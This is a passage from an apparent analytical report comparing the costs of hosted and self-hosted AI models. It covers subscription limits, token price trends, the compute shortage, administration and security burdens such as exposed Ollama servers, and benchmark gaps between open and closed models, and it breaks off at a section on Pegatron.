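If API prices include a 75% margin, serving those tokens costs OpenAI $3,500 and Anthropic $2,000. OpenAI would then lose money on any $200 subscriber who used more than about 6% of the limit, and Anthropic on any who used more than 10%. The plans can cover their costs only if most subscribers stay well below their limits.

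Few people will run agents up to the weekly limit every week, but ordinary heavy users also get a lot for their money. The programmer Simon Willison, who describes himself as only a moderately heavy user, had two $100 plans and used $2,180 of tokens at API prices in 30 days (*I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*).

Usage limits cap what a provider can lose on each subscriber. Anthropic sets a five-hour limit and a weekly limit. The $100 plan allows five times as much usage as the $20 plan over either period. The $200 plan allows ten times as much as the $20 plan per week and has no five-hour limit for verified accounts. Anthropic states these limits as multiples of the $20 plan's allowance, not in tokens, so subscribers can't work out in advance what they are paying per token.

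A provider can raise the real price of a plan by lowering its limits. ChatGPT's $200 plan still cost $200 in October 2026 but included half as much usage as before, according to Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026), which cites PCWorld.

Providers also restrict what subscribers can do with a plan. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped its subscriptions from covering OpenClaw, a third-party agent tool, and moved those users to pay-as-you-go prices. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, wrote that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" (Tangermann, 2026, *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*). Large companies have mostly lost flat pricing. Allen blames their rapidly rising bills on the change from a fee per employee to a charge per token. These bills are also hard to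 predict because one agent can start others.

### Open models and competing hosts

If one third-party host charges much more than it costs to run an open-weight model, another can undercut it, so the price should fall towards cost. The owner of a closed model competes only with other models, which is weaker competition.

In May 2026, Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, and OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells Kimi at close to cost. If that is right and OpenAI's margin is 50%, GPT-5.5 costs $15 to run, 3.75 times as much as Kimi, and the margin doubles its price. If the margin is 75%, GPT-5.5 costs less than twice as much to run as Kimi, and the margin quadruples its price. Either way, much of the saving from replacing GPT-5.5 with a self-hosted Kimi comes from switching models, which customers can also do by using a hosted Kimi.

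Small users gain little by running such models themselves. A firm that generates 10 million tokens a month on a $5,000 graphics card pays about $14 per million. A hosted service charges $1.80 for a million output tokens and two million input tokens on MiniMax M3. Running that model locally at 4 bits per parameter would take about 214 GB of memory, nearly seven times what the card has.

Some prices may be below cost. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a note for investors, argues that the cheapest tokens are sold at a loss, which private lenders are covering. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, describes a price war among Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. A customer who chooses hosting because of such a price can switch if it rises, but someone who has bought a machine has already spent the money.

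Cheap Chinese models have also forced American companies to lower their prices. In the summer, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then its cheapest model, by 80% and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* presents the cuts as a response to models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that customers worried about costs were switching to Chinese models.

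Prices kept falling in the autumn. GPT-6 Sol costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5.1. The largest cut was to Anthropic's smallest model. Haiku 4.5 cost $1 for input and $5 for output at the end of August, and Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth as much. This is less than MiniMax M3 cost in the summer, so an open-weight model is no longer always the cheapest choice.

Only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp use open-source or Chinese models, according to Roytburg. That figure is hard to compare with the much higher share on Vercel's gateway, because Ramp counts companies and Vercel counts tokens. The effective price that businesses pay large American companies also fell between 1 August and early September, by 38% at OpenAI, to 48 cents per million tokens, and by 22% at Anthropic, to 90 cents.

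### The shortage of computing capacity in 2026

Token prices fell even though chips were scarce. In January, Amazon raised the price of reserved time on its AI chips by about 15%, and H100 rental prices began to rise after falling since the previous April, according to FundaAI, an investment newsletter. In the spring, the blogger Alderson saw a series of outages at Anthropic as a sign that the company was short of capacity. Its Claude app had been available 98.92% of the time over 30 days, equivalent to about eight hours of downtime. Outages can have other causes, but Anthropic also reduced its subscribers' limits at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times.

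Epoch AI estimated in May that the world's capacity to run models of a fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. It based the demand estimate on growth in the tokens that Google and other providers had processed. It also calculated that Nvidia's newest chips, if they all ran Kimi K2.6, could generate 20 billion tokens per second for short requests but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens of input. By its calculation, if every software engineer who uses AI daily did so as heavily as engineers at Apple or Meta, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The upper figure is eight times what the chips could supply for long requests.

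The demand estimate is the weaker of the two. As Epoch AI acknowledges, Google's count includes tokens from small, cheap models, and some of the growth happened because prices fell, so demand for large models at a constant price may have grown more slowly. In November, Epoch AI reported that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, faster than its earlier estimate for inference in general but well short of tenfold.

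Epoch AI expected a shortage to make the best models more expensive and move everyday users to smaller ones, which is roughly what happened. OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 in the spring and $50 for GPT-6 Astra in the autumn. The price of the most expensive Claude model on general sale rose from $25 for Opus 4.8 to $50 for Fable 5, then fell to $40 for Fable 5.2. Each new model was also more capable.

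Much of the rationing happened through limits. On 23 June, Anthropic removed Fable 5 from its flat plans and said it would return "when sufficient capacity allows", according to Finout, which sells software for tracking cloud costs. By late November, Fable was back on the $100 and $200 plans, where subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. Subscribers on the $20 plan had to buy credits to use it.

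Phillips (2026) reported at the end of November, in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, that chip rental prices rose and token prices fell over the year as a whole. Both changes hurt anyone who rents chips to run an open model. If the rent rises by 15%, as Amazon's did in January, and the hosted price falls by 41%, as the average price businesses paid did between March and September, the renter must process nearly twice as many tokens on each chip to break even.

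## The work of administering a model

Someone has to install a self-hosted model, keep it running and replace it when it falls behind. Hosted providers' staff do most of this for their customers. In the opinion piece *Why locally hosted models are not the answer*, Whitehouse (2026), a chief technology officer, says the benefit of cloud services is mostly that customers hand over management, security and maintenance.

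Break-even calculations tend to leave out the work of administering a model. The formulas of Pan and colleagues and the small-business guide *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) count only hardware and electricity.

### What the administrator does

| Task | When it comes up | Does it grow with the number of users? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and testing a model | At the start, and again for each replacement | Little |
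| Installing the serving software | Once per machine, with repairs after some updates | Only if more users need more machines |
| Connecting tools and accounts | Once per tool and once per person | Yes |
| Watching for faults | All the time | Somewhat, because more people try more things |
| Patching security holes | Whenever a developer publishes a fix | Little |
| Replacing the model | Every few months, to keep up | Little, unless users have built tools around the old one |
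| Handling outages | Unpredictably | The repair takes as long, but more people wait for it |

Installation can go wrong in many ways. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, examined 705 failures that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, up to April 2025. In 61% of them the program crashed, for example because the model ran out of memory or received data in a format it could not handle. The software environment caused 46% of the failures, often through incompatible versions of two programs, and users' own settings caused another 25%. The reports come from people who asked for help, so they don't show how often an installation fails. Some of those people were also adapting a model to their own data, which is harder than running it.

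Faults that don't stop the program are harder to notice. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) covers five programs that run models, including llama.cpp and vLLM. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), the study identified 929 bugs, and more than 35% of them caused wrong output, freezes or other symptoms short of a crash. An automatic alarm can detect that a server has stopped, but noticing that its answers have got worse usually requires someone to read them or a set of test questions run regularly.

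Models also go out of date quickly. Peng and colleagues began their test of a self-hosted coding model with GLM-5.1, which came out on 7 April 2026. GLM-5.2 came out 67 days later and scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark, up from 40 for GLM-5.1. The hosted price was the same for both, so a host's customer could upgrade by changing the model name in a settings file. A self-hoster had to download about 465 GB of weights, load them and repeat the tests. Self-hosters can skip an upgrade, but they then fall further behind what hosted customers get for the same price.

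When a hosted service goes down, as Anthropic's did in the spring, the provider's engineers repair it, and customers can send their requests to another provider in the meantime. A firm with one server has to wait until its own administrator is free. A week has 168 hours, so keeping someone on duty all the time takes more than four people working 40 hours each. At most small firms, a server that failed on Friday night would have to stay down until Monday.

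### The cost per user

Administration costs each user:

monthly cost per user = hours per month × hourly wage ÷ number of users

Suppose an administrator earns $50 an hour and spends a fixed ten hours a month on the system, plus six minutes a month on each user. Administration then costs $505 a month for a single user, $55 each for ten users, $17.50 each for forty, and $5.50 each for a thousand. I chose these hours only to illustrate how the fixed cost per user nearly disappears when many people share the system, while the cost of the work for each user stays the same.

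One hour of administration a month can take most or all of a small firm's saving. The firm that uses 10 million tokens a month and saves about $70 by replacing GPT-5 keeps $20 after paying for one hour at $50. Its $2,000 card then takes eight and a half years to pay for itself instead of 29 months. If the saving is about $40, as it is with the corrected ratio of input to output tokens, the firm loses money every month. Against a hosted open model at 68 cents per million tokens, the saving is $5.60, which pays for less than seven minutes of work. These figures exclude the initial setup, and a 40-hour week of setup costs $2,000, the card's launch price.

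At a very large scale, wages hardly affect the decision. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates the yearly cost of a conversational assistant at about $6 million through a closed model's API and $200,000 on the company's own hardware. The hardware figure leaves out engineers and on-call staff, but the company could spend $400,000 a year on them and still pay a tenth of the API price. Both figures are rough internal estimates, and the API figure uses list prices.

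The saving is much smaller when the alternative is a third-party host for the same model. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on building AI that an organisation controls itself, reports that self-hosting GLM-5.2 cost 19.7% less than buying it from such hosts. If that figure leaves out staff time, a firm would need a hosting bill of about $41,000 a month before the saving paid for one full-time administrator at $50 an hour. At GLM-5.2's list price, that is about 17 billion tokens a month, assuming two input tokens per output token. According to the paper, managed services arguably cost less overall because they simplify the engineering, but a customer who depends on one may have no easy way out if prices rise.

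### Grayhat's two attempts

In *Create Your Own Work Stack*, Bazaz, Amjad and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt at self-hosting by their company, Grayhat Developers, which builds software for startups and has fewer than 40 people. Grayhat paid about $325 a month for commercial AI: $175 for seven Claude seats, $140 for seven subscriptions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and $10 for extra usage. Its records showed that it had used more than 25.9 billion tokens. Even if that was a whole year's use, Grayhat paid only about 15 cents per million tokens, so self-hosting could not save it much money.

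The company first tried to replace the paid models completely with open ones. Its engineers found the models that ran on ordinary hardware too slow or not good enough for complicated programming. They kept the commercial agents for that work and gave simpler jobs to a small Google model, Gemma, running on a PC with a 16 GB graphics card. The local model looked things up in the company's documents, summarised them for the coding agents, and turned the agents' notes into entries in its task tracker.

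Bazaz and colleagues estimated that 30–40% of the commercial workload was coordination of this kind and that the local model could handle about 90% of it. The local model could therefore handle 27–36% of the total workload, which corresponds to $88 to $117 of the monthly bill.

The first version failed because people did not use it. Each employee had to install a chat program, LobeHub, on their own device and follow a tutorial to connect it to the company's tools. Demonstrations went well, but even a team of engineers struggled to set it up reliably. In interviews with 11 employees, 8 of the 28 comments were about setup and 7 about connecting tools.

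For the second version, Grayhat ran one copy of a different program, LibreChat, on its own server and configured the connections centrally. Users only had to log in to each tool. Bazaz and colleagues report better feedback and more use, but give no usage figures. Setup now accounted for 3 of 39 comments, while comments about reliability rose from 2 to 7. The second set of comments came from informal messages on Discord, a chat service, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. Still, one would expect this change when the work moves from users to whoever runs the server.

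That work was considerable. Routing requests to the machine across the office network was harder than the team expected. They added a schedule so the server did not run all day and night, a backup power supply for power cuts, and software to monitor the machines and catch errors. Bazaz and colleagues write that building the monitoring software "diverted engineering attention from other commercial work".

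The local model costs $10 to $30 a month to run, which leaves $58 to $107 of the estimated saving. At $50 an hour, one to two hours of an engineer's time each month would use that up. Bazaz and colleagues list maintenance among the remaining costs but do not say how many hours it takes. The hardware is an additional cost.

The saving is also uncertain, because it is the company's own estimate, made without a controlled baseline while several other things changed. Almost all of the $325 went on flat subscriptions, so moving a third of the work to a local model lowers the bill only if Grayhat cancels some of them. Dropping two Claude seats and two Codex subscriptions would save $90. Bazaz and colleagues call the estimated saving of $88 to $117 "cost-equivalent" and do not report a smaller bill. The company did gain some privacy, since it now sends less internal information to outside providers.

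### Servers left open to the internet

Whoever runs a server is also responsible for keeping strangers out of it. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but it does not ask for a password, so changing one setting to share the model with colleagues can also open it to everyone on the internet.

Many owners have left their servers open to the public internet. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) found 320,102 publicly reachable services in April 2025, across 15 programs used to run or build AI systems. Almost half were Ollama servers, and in a sample of 384 of these, 80% answered requests without a login. SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, counted 175,108 exposed Ollama machines over 293 days in *Silent Brothers*. More than a third appeared only once, and about 23,000 produced most of the activity.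 Nearly half could call tools, so a stranger might be able to make the model operate other software.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that a scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026 found 7,675 open Ollama servers. On 4,209 of them, or 55%, the list of installed models contained signs that strangers had accessed the server. Some of these traces dated from June, so the servers' owners had not noticed or removed them in about five months. Rapid7's total is much lower than SentinelLABS's, but this does not mean that the problem has shrunk, because SentinelLABS counted every machine it saw over most of a year.

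Intruders can use the owner's hardware and electricity, and may reach files and company systems connected to the model. Cornelißen advises an owner who finds an unexplained model to disconnect the server, save the evidence, change every password and key stored on it, and reinstall it from scratch. If personal data may have leaked, European law can require the owner to notify the authorities within 72 hours. A working day spent on this response costs $400 at $50 an hour, almost six months of what the small firm saves compared with using GPT-5.

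Exposed servers quickly attract malicious requests. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that the company Vectoral set up in late October. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests, about 1,100 a day each, mostly from programs checking what was on the server. Vectoral sells protection against fraud and abuse, so it has a reason to publicise the threat.

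The software around the model needs protecting too. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 267,915 addresses exposing AI-related software in July 2026, 63% more than nine months earlier (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*). The largest group, 113,926 machines, ran n8n, which connects AI agents to other services and stores the passwords for them. Of the n8n servers that reported their version, 76% ran one affected by a critical flaw, though Sabin (2026) notes in *Companies are building with AI* that this does not prove anyone could exploit those machines.

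These surveys cannot show what share of self-hosters make such mistakes, because nobody knows how many servers are properly closed. A model that accepts requests only from the computer it runs on avoids most of the danger. Hosted services have failures too. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a test in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone using them. Afterwards, OpenRouter disconnected three of its hosts, which carried at most 0.5% of its traffic. OpenRouter could cut them off for all its customers at once, which no one can do for thousands of servers in homes and offices.

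### Whether installers and agents can do the work

Installation already takes much less work, since programs such as Ollama need only one command, and Grayhat plans to package its system for one-click installation. Better default settings could also remove some of the security work. Hou and colleagues sent the same kind of unauthenticated requests to Open WebUI, a chat page often installed on top of Ollama, and only 2 of 381 servers responded. Part of the difference may come from how the two programs are built, but it suggests that owners are safer when software is secure by default.

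Easy installation can also spread a bad setting to people who would not know to look for it. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* reported that Nvidia's NemoClaw left the model server accessible without a login when it used Ollama on Windows. A malicious web page could have used this to plant lasting instructions in the model.

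AI agents may be able to take over more of the routine work. About 70% of the failures that Yu and colleagues studied came from the software environment or users' settings, and an agent can often fix such problems by reading the error message and trying another version. But Grayhat's staff used coding agents every day, and the servers still took up engineers' time.

An agent that controls a server also needs securing. OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent, released its first control panel on 5 January 2026. Six days later Censys found two of these panels exposed to the internet, and by 7 April it found 85,478. By July more than 54,000 were still exposed, according to Sabin.

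If an agent cut the small firm's hour of administration to ten minutes, the labour would cost about $8 a month. The savings over GPT-5 would then cover the $2,000 card in 33 months, only four months later than with no labour. Compared with a hosted open model, the firm saves $5.60 a month, which is less than even ten minutes of labour would cost.

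## What local models can and cannot do compared with hosted ones

Cheaper tokens save money only if the model can do the task. Two quality gaps matter, and people often confuse them. The open–closed gap is the difference between the best open-weight model and the best closed one, and it affects everyone who uses open models, including through a host. The size gap is the difference between a model that fits on a personal machine and the largest models, open or closed. It affects only people who run models on modest hardware.

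### The open–closed gap

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time, by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's benchmark score. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many benchmarks. The average difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when the estimate was about three months.

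Raschka (2026) made a newer estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in early November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Raschka compares only public models, so the labs may have reached these scores earlier in private.

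Few people could run either model at home. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and needs about 550 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. Kimi K3, the version before K3.1 Pro, needs more than twice that. For most people, the practical way to use the best open models is through a host.

### Why the difference in use can be larger

Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, and that choice can affect how capable a model looks. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, looked about as capable as closed models that were two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, ran its own set of benchmarks and found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026). CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had the results, and two of the nine use private tasks that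 developers cannot easily train on.

These are some of CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the best closed model in the test.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer difficult science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix bugs in real software | 81% | 74% |
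| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Solve abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewrite a program in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

The two models' scores are close on short-answer questions and well-known public tests, but far apart on the private tests and the hacking challenges. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks, so that figure is less certain than the others.

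An average over many benchmarks can also hide a weakness in one skill. The best open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October, and about seven months behind in judging photos of half-built IKEA furniture in September, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. When a model had to find several facts in a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%, according to Mozilla. On a benchmark of professional office work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which by the usual Elo formula means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time.

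Some gaps between open and closed models close within weeks. In Mozilla's July figures, summarised by Carey in *Mozilla Report*, the best closed model scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents at the command line, and the best open model scored 67.9%. By September, Kimi K3 had scored 88.3% and OpenAI's Sol 88.8%. Developers ran most of the September tests themselves, so CAISI's finding about DeepSeek is a reason for some caution.

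Two models with similar lags can also differ greatly in usefulness. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. The claim about R1 is sweeping, but the reasoning is sound, because a lag of a few months matters much less once a model is good enough for a job.

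### Models that fit on a personal machine

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one RTX 5090 could run models that matched the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. EXAONE 4.0, the 32-billion-parameter model in the break-even example, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier. GPT-5, which EXAONE 4.0 replaced in that example, scored 85%. Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The estimate is now more than a year old, and the card costs about twice as much as it did then.

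According to newer figures from Mozilla, the best model that ran on a single server in September 2026 was 10 points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best that ran on a single graphics processor was 23 points below it. GLM-5.2 scored 11 points more than GLM-5.1, so the 23-point gap is about two upgrades of that size.

A computer with more memory narrows the gap. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the score of the best open model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the same index over those two years. The later model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits only with many of its weights stored in 2 bits. If the 47 comes from a test of the uncompressed model, the laptop version is probably worse.

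*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models and found that compressing them from 16 to 8 bits per parameter lowered accuracy on hard questions by about 2.5 percentage points, and going from 8 to 4 bits lowered it by about as much again. That is a larger loss than the 1.0% Meta measured for Muse Glimmer. But a 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits scored slightly higher on graduate-level questions (49.0%) than a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits (48.5%), while using slightly less memory. Someone with limited memory is usually better off compressing a larger model than running a smaller one uncompressed.

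### How many ordinary questions a local model can answer

*Intelligence per Watt* is mainly a study of whether small models could take over work from data centres. Most of its researchers are at Stanford University, and two are at Together AI, which hosts open-weight models. The team collected about a million queries: 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning problems, mostly in science and mathematics, and 38,500 exam questions. Each query was a single message with no follow-up. The team ran more than 20 local models, none newer than October 2025, on eight types of chip, from an Apple desktop computer to data-centre hardware.

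The study counts a model as local if it uses at most 20 billion parameters per token. That definition includes OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters in total. Its weights take about 60 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on a Mac with 128 GB of memory but not on an RTX 5090.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues counted a correct answer as a success on reasoning problems and exam questions. Chat prompts have no single right answer, so another AI model, GPT-4o, compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, the best open-weight model on a popular ranking in August 2025. A win or a tie counted as a success. Success in chat therefore means that a small open model did at least as well as a large open one, which is a lower bar than matching the best closed model.

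The chat test also barely separates good models from better ones. GPT-OSS-120B won or tied 89.2% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 89.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 88.1% and GPT-5 only 81.9%. Either most of the prompts were too easy to show a difference, or the judging favored a certain style. Nearly half of the prompts concerned arts, design, sport, entertainment or media.

GPT-OSS-120B, the best single model, succeeded on 71.3% of queries, up from 48.7% for the best local model of 2024 and 23.2% for the best of 2023. The study's headline figure, 88.7%, is the share of queries on which at least one of the 20-odd models succeeded. To get that result, a person would need all the models installed and a way to know which one to use for each query.

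Counting this way also gives credit for lucky guesses. One of the exams offers ten choices per question, so if 20 models all guessed at random, at least one would be right on 88% of the questions. The models did much better than chance individually, but their combined score of more than 92% on that exam must come partly from having so many attempts.

The 88.7% is also hard to reconcile with the study's appendix. In the main results, at least one local model solved 88.3% of the reasoning problems, but a table in the appendix gives 63.0%. The same table gives 98.4% for chat, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the average of the two appendix figures, 80.7%, to estimate savings. Whichever figure is right, the share varies widely by subject. In architecture and engineering, local models could handle 98.9% of the chat prompts but only 40.8% of the reasoning problems.

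On an iPhone 16 Pro, a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits was right 38% of the time and took 37 seconds per question. On a Mac, the same model was right 44.5% of the time and took 3.5 seconds per question.

An appendix compares the same open models on a Mac and on a server with eight H100 chips, using 165 questions that require tools and 80 command-line tasks, all with many steps. This shows the effect of the hardware but does not measure the gap to closed models. On the Mac, MiniMax-M2.5 completed 37.5% of the command-line tasks and 14.2% of the tool tasks, compared with 39.7% and 16.4% on the server. The small loss probably comes from compressing the model to fit on the Mac, which also took about 11 times as long.

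### Energy and splitting the work

Intelligence per watt is the share of queries a model gets right divided by the power the chip draws. By this measure, data-centre chips were at least 1.4 times as efficient as Apple's M4 Max running the same model. The measure doesn't account for how long each answer takes, which affects the electricity bill. Nvidia's B200 gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as the M4 Max, and a specialised chip from SambaNova gave 6.5 to 7.4 times as many.

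These tests ran one query at a time, which suits a personal computer but leaves most of a data-centre chip's capacity unused. The B200 was 11 to 20 times as efficient with 64 queries at once as with one. Running Qwen3-8B with 64 queries at once, it got about 28 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as the M4 Max.

For one person, the electricity costs little. A thousand queries to Qwen3-8B use about 4.2 kilowatt-hours on the M4 Max's graphics processor, which costs 63 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The difference in energy use matters more to a power grid if millions of people move their queries to local machines.

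Saad-Falcon and colleagues also estimated what a service would save by using a router, a program that decides where each query goes, to send easy queries to small models on Macs and hard ones to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. They simulated a day's traffic of 80.2 million queries. Compared with sending everything to the large model, a perfect router cut energy use by 80.4% and cost by 73.8%. A router that was right 80% of the time cut them by 64.3% and 59.0%. The study's claim of 60% to 80% savings is based on these figures.

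Saad-Falcon and colleagues say most of the benefit comes from using a smaller model. They priced the queries at what OpenRouter charged for each model in August 2025 and left out the purchase price of the machines, so the cost saving does not come from owning Macs. A customer can save about as much by sending easy queries to a small hosted model, with no hardware to buy or maintain.

The simulation also assumes that a routing mistake costs only money, because every misrouted query ends up at the large model. Real routers also mistakenly send hard questions to small models, which may return wrong answers that nobody notices.

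### The UN University's chatbot

The United Nations University split the work more simply, by letting staff choose the model. Its chatbot answers questions such as how to claim travel expenses, using internal documents. Staff can pick Qwen or Gemma running on the university's own hardware, or a hosted model, so the developers could compare the two options on the same questions from the same people. The university's *Going Inference-Token Free* concludes that the local models handle routine questions well enough, but that advanced research and complex reasoning still need hosted ones.

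Much of this result comes from the software around the model. It searches the documents by meaning and by keyword, and rephrases the question if it finds too little. The model then only has to turn the passages into a clear answer. A separate step checks that the documents support the answer and that the citations are accurate. If either check fails, the system tries again or declines to answer.

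The evidence is thin, since UNU gives neither scores nor the number of questions and calls its results early. It also describes local queries as free, which ignores the cost of the hardware and of the staff who built the system. Its main complaint about the local models is speed. One person waits a reasonable time, but when many people ask at once, their requests queue for the same machine.

The result still fits the Stanford study and Grayhat's experience. Local models do well at finding and restating an answer that is already in a document, and organisations have a lot of that work.

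### The cost of a completed task

A model that fails often creates work for someone else, so a fair comparison uses the cost of a finished task instead of the cost of a token:

cost per completed task = model cost + checking + failure rate × cost of repair

Suppose a company uses an agent to fix software bugs. A developer who costs $50 an hour spends six minutes checking each fix, and an hour redoing it if it is wrong. The failure rates come from CAISI's results on SWE-Bench Verified, where GPT-5.5 failed 19% of tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro failed 26%. Suppose also that the closed model costs $3 per task, about what the 50-step agent described earlier would cost at Claude Opus 4.8's prices, and that the open models cost nothing to run. The third column shows a smaller model that fits on a personal machine, with an assumed failure rate of 40%.

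| | Closed model | Large open model | Small local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cost | $3.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Checking | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Failure rate × $50 repair | $9.50 | $13.00 | $20.00 |
| Cost per completed task | $17.50 | $18.00 | $25.00 |

The closed model is the cheapest overall, even though the others are free. It costs only slightly less than the large open model, which becomes cheaper if a repair takes less than about 51 minutes. The small local model is cheaper than the closed one only if a repair takes less than about 17 minutes.

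For short questions, a small local model can be cheaper than Claude Fable 5.2, even counting its extra mistakes. A question with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs 3.6 cents on Fable. If the small model gives one more bad answer in every hundred, and each takes the user a minute to correct, the extra mistakes cost 0.8 cents per question. But the same question costs about a twentieth of a cent on Claude Haiku 5.5, so running a local model instead saves 45 cents per thousand questions.

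Cheap models are more useful when a test program can check their answers, because the system can try again after a failure. A model that succeeds 60% of the time would succeed within three tries 94% of the time if each try were independent. The real figure is lower because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard task, but retrying costs little on a machine that would otherwise sit idle. Work with no automatic check is riskier because a person has to read every answer, and the errors they miss can cost far more than fixing them would have.

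The cost of a task is hard to predict from a model's price per token, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar ability. DeepSeek charged 23% less for output and more than twice as much for uncached input. Across seven benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive per task. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so these figures leave out the cost of failures.

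### Why the gap matters more for long tasks

Errors add up over a long task. Suppose one model gets each step right 99.5% of the time and another 99%. Hardly anyone would notice the difference on a single question. But if one uncorrected error ruins the result, the better model completes a 50-step task 78% of the time and the other 61%. At 100 steps, the rates fall to 61% and 37%. Agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so real success rates fall more slowly, but a less accurate model has more mistakes to fix.

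The evaluation group METR measures the length of task that AI models can complete half the time, in hours of a skilled person's work. Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, had a task length of about 12 hours. Mozilla estimated that closed models' task lengths were 1.74 times those of comparable open models, so an open counterpart would manage about 7 hours. Either would do for a one-hour task, but only the closed model would succeed more than half the time on a ten-hour task. Mozilla also found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates the open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Epoch AI found that the gap widened slightly between October and May, which makes that doubtful.

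Failure also costs more on a long task. If a person needs eight hours at $50 an hour to redo the work, a 7-percentage-point difference in failure rate is worth $28 per task, far more than the $3 of tokens in the bug-fixing example. For a question that takes a minute to fix, the same difference is worth about 6 cents.

At the speeds Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured, a job that takes ten minutes on the eight-chip server would take nearly two hours on the Mac. An agent's growing history also takes up memory that a small machine needs for the weights. Saad-Falcon and colleagues capped their main queries at 32,000 characters, or roughly 8,000 tokens. The 50-step agent's history reaches 118,000 tokens, so the 71.3% and 88.7% success rates are little evidence of how a local model would do on that kind of work.

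## Which companies gain from self-hosting

A company is more likely than an individual to gain from its own hardware, because many employees or customers can share it. The most detailed measurement comes from Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, where self-hosting either saved 40% or cost 44% more, depending on who paid for the chips' idle hours.

### One developer at Pegatron

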